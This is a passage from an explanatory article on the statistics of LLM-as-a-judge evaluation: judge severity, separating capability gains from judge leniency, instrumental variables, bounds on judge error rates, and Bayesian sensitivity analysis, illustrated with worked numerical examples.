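log [P(mark c + 1) / P(mark c)] = θ − α − τ(c)

where θ (theta) is the quality of the answer, α (alpha) is the judge's severity and τ(c) (tau) is the difficulty of moving up from mark c. If one judge's α is 0.7 higher than another's, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks are about half as large. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind to ratings of summaries, with an extra term for the aspect of quality under assessment. It fits human and LLM raters separately, which allows the two groups to use the marks differently.

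To estimate severity, the analyst needs judges that mark some of the same answers or are linked through other judges' overlapping answers. If Judge A marks only answers from 2023 and Judge B only answers from 2026, the analyst cannot tell whether lower scores come from a harsher judge or weaker answers. The analyst also has to choose a zero point, because adding the same amount to every θ and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Sunkavalli used the human scores as the zero point. Using the average judge instead did not change the judges' order or the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient. The analyst can therefore compare the judges' severity with each other without human scores, but needs those scores to compare the judges with human markers.

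The model also assumes that a judge is equally severe towards all answers, but several judges in the essay studies marked strong essays more harshly than weak ones.

### Rising capability or growing leniency?

If models improve by 0.5 units of θ a year and the judge's severity stays the same, θ − α rises by 0.5 a year. It rises by the same amount if the models do not improve but the judge's severity towards each new year's models falls by 0.5. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which explanation is right.

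Adding judges solves only part of the problem, because if they all become more lenient by the same amount, the rise in scores still looks like a gain in capability. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs anchors, which are answers from several periods whose quality is known from a source other than the judges.

A statistical model can return an estimate even when the data don't determine it, because the analyst or the software has added an assumption. Katoch and colleagues fitted a statistical model with several judge biases to data from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. They estimated a judge's preference for models from its own family at 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 60% win rate. An analyst can separate this preference from ability only if judges from different families assess the same models. If one company's model is the only judge, an equal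 preference for all of that company's models raises their scores just as higher ability would.

The corrected estimates also need checking against outside evidence. The correction raised the estimated ability of models affiliated with a judge's provider, although removing favouritism should lower it. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such estimates at scale.

Judge scores alone can sometimes rank the models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with unlimited data, pass-or-fail scores rank models correctly if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. The scores alone don't show the size of a gain, because a judged gain of 6 points is a true gain of 10 points if J is 0.6 but 7.5 points if J is 0.8.

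With three or more marks, even the order can be ambiguous. Suppose a judge gives two models these shares of marks:

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Model B | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.8 |

Suppose a judge gives a 2 to 10% of Model A's answers and 30% of Model B's, and its scores average 1.9 for A and 1.8 for B. If the judge is perfect, Model A is better. But if it gives a 1 to half the answers that deserve a 2 and marks all the others correctly, then 20% of A's answers and 60% of B's deserve a 2, and the true averages are 2.0 for A and 2.1 for B. Even if we know that the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its scores alone can't show which model is better.

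### A second score as an instrument

Economists often correct for noise in an explanatory variable by using a second measurement of it as an instrument. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much the use of an AI product rises with each mark of quality, and two judges give scores S₁ and S₂. The instrumental-variable (IV) estimate is

Cov(use, S₂) / Cov(S₁, S₂)

If both judges' errors are classical and unrelated to each other, the noise drops out of both covariances, and the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

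The method fails if both judges' errors fall as true quality rises, because the errors are then correlated with quality and with each other. If the first judge's λ is 0.7 and the judges' remaining noise is uncorrelated, the IV estimate is the true effect divided by 0.7, about 43% too large.

Ordinary least squares, by contrast, often understates the effect. With a λ of 0.7, a variance of 1 in true quality and a noise variance of 0.5, it gives 0.71 times the true effect. The true effect then lies between the two estimates, so the analyst can report them as lower and upper limits. These limits are valid only when there is enough noise for least squares to understate the effect. If the noise variance were only 0.1, both estimates would be too high, at 1.19 and 1.43 times the true effect.

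The limits also fail if the judges share too much noise. If each judge's noise has a variance of 0.5 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the IV estimate falls to 0.95 times the true effect, so both estimates are too low. Shared errors are common enough among LLM judges to make this a serious risk.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, least squares understates the effect of true quality on the outcome if the judge is imperfect but better than chance, and its errors are unrelated to the outcome once true quality is known. Two judges can then give a better lower limit on that effect. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each judge independently accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones.

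| Estimate | Result as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|
| Least squares with one judge | 0.63 |
| Least squares on answers where the judges agree | 0.88 |
| IV | 1.67 |

Keeping only the answers on which the judges agree raises the lower limit because it removes many of the misclassified answers.

These methods apply when judge scores are the explanatory variable. In a capability trend, the scores are the outcome, so a second judge only gives a second estimate of the slope.

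### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

Even rough knowledge of a pass-or-fail judge's error rates narrows the range of possible true accuracy for the models it grades. Suppose its TPR is between 85% and 95% and its FPR is between 20% and 40%. It accepts 60% of an old model's answers and 70% of a new model's.

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, J is between 0.45 and 0.75, and the true gain is between 13 and 22 points. If the rates can differ between the models within those limits, the true gain could be anywhere from −7 to +41 points. Most of the first range's precision comes from assuming equal error rates.

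*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on a judge's error rates to get more from a small labelled sample. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit the labelled and unlabelled answers together, considering only error rates within the limits. This stops a few unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate.

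Shen and colleagues calculate the limits from the labels, using 75% credible intervals. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given the labels and an assumption that all rates were equally likely beforehand. The limits would be about 71% and 94% if the judge recognised 9 of 10 labelled cases, and about 86% and 93% if it recognised 90 of 100.

The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other unstratified methods tested. A simple average would need roughly 10% more labels to get the same reduction. A stratified version, which grouped answers by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

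The estimate will be biased if the limits set on the judge's error rate exclude the true rate. For a trend, the labels used to set those limits should come from every period, because limits based only on the oldest models would have the same weakness as transported calibration.

### Reporting a range of slopes

If there are no labels at all, the analyst can still show how the conclusion depends on the judge's possible errors. Under the model with compression and drift, the fitted slope is λβ + γ, so the true slope is

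β = (fitted slope − γ) / λ

Suppose the fitted slope is 0.8 marks a year, and the analyst thinks λ is between 0.7 and 1 and γ is between −0.1 and 0.2. The table shows the true slope for several combinations of λ and γ.

| | γ = −0.1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| λ = 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| λ = 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

The true slope is therefore between 0.6 and about 1.29 marks a year. The data support a claim that the models are improving, but not that they are gaining at least 0.7 marks a year. Only a drift of at least 0.8 marks a year could produce the fitted slope without any improvement.

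The range of 0.6 to 1.29 leaves out sampling error. If the 95% interval for the fitted slope is 0.7 to 0.9, applying the same calculation to both ends widens the range to 0.5 to 1.43. Marking more answers could narrow it towards 0.6 to 1.29, but no further.

The analyst has to justify the ranges for λ and γ, preferably before seeing the fitted slope. The essay studies suggest values of λ from about 0.5 to 1.08, so 0.7 to 1 may be too narrow for open-ended work. With the wider range and the same limits on drift, the true slope is between 0.56 and 1.8. There is even less evidence about γ, which affects whether there is a trend at all.

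A Bayesian analysis replaces each range with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. If every combination of λ and γ in the original ranges were equally likely, the true slope would have a 95% probability of being between 0.65 and 1.18. This interval is narrower than the full range only because the prior gives little probability to the combinations that produce the most extreme slopes. The analyst can't tell from the judge scores whether that prior is reasonable, so they should repeat the calculation with other priors.

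Vossler and colleagues used this approach to rank models without labels. Their priors allow for uncertainty about the judges' accuracy and how much the judges' error rates vary between models. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini judged 19 models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true rank for 89% of the models, compared with 56% for intervals that accounted only for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

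The rankings on GPQA hardly changed when the priors allowed the judges' error rates to vary much more between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the original and new rankings fell to 0.77, so that ranking depended substantially on the assumption that the judges treated all models alike. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, even the Bayesian intervals contained the true rank for only 74% of the models, which shows that priors that seem cautious can still understate the judges' errors.
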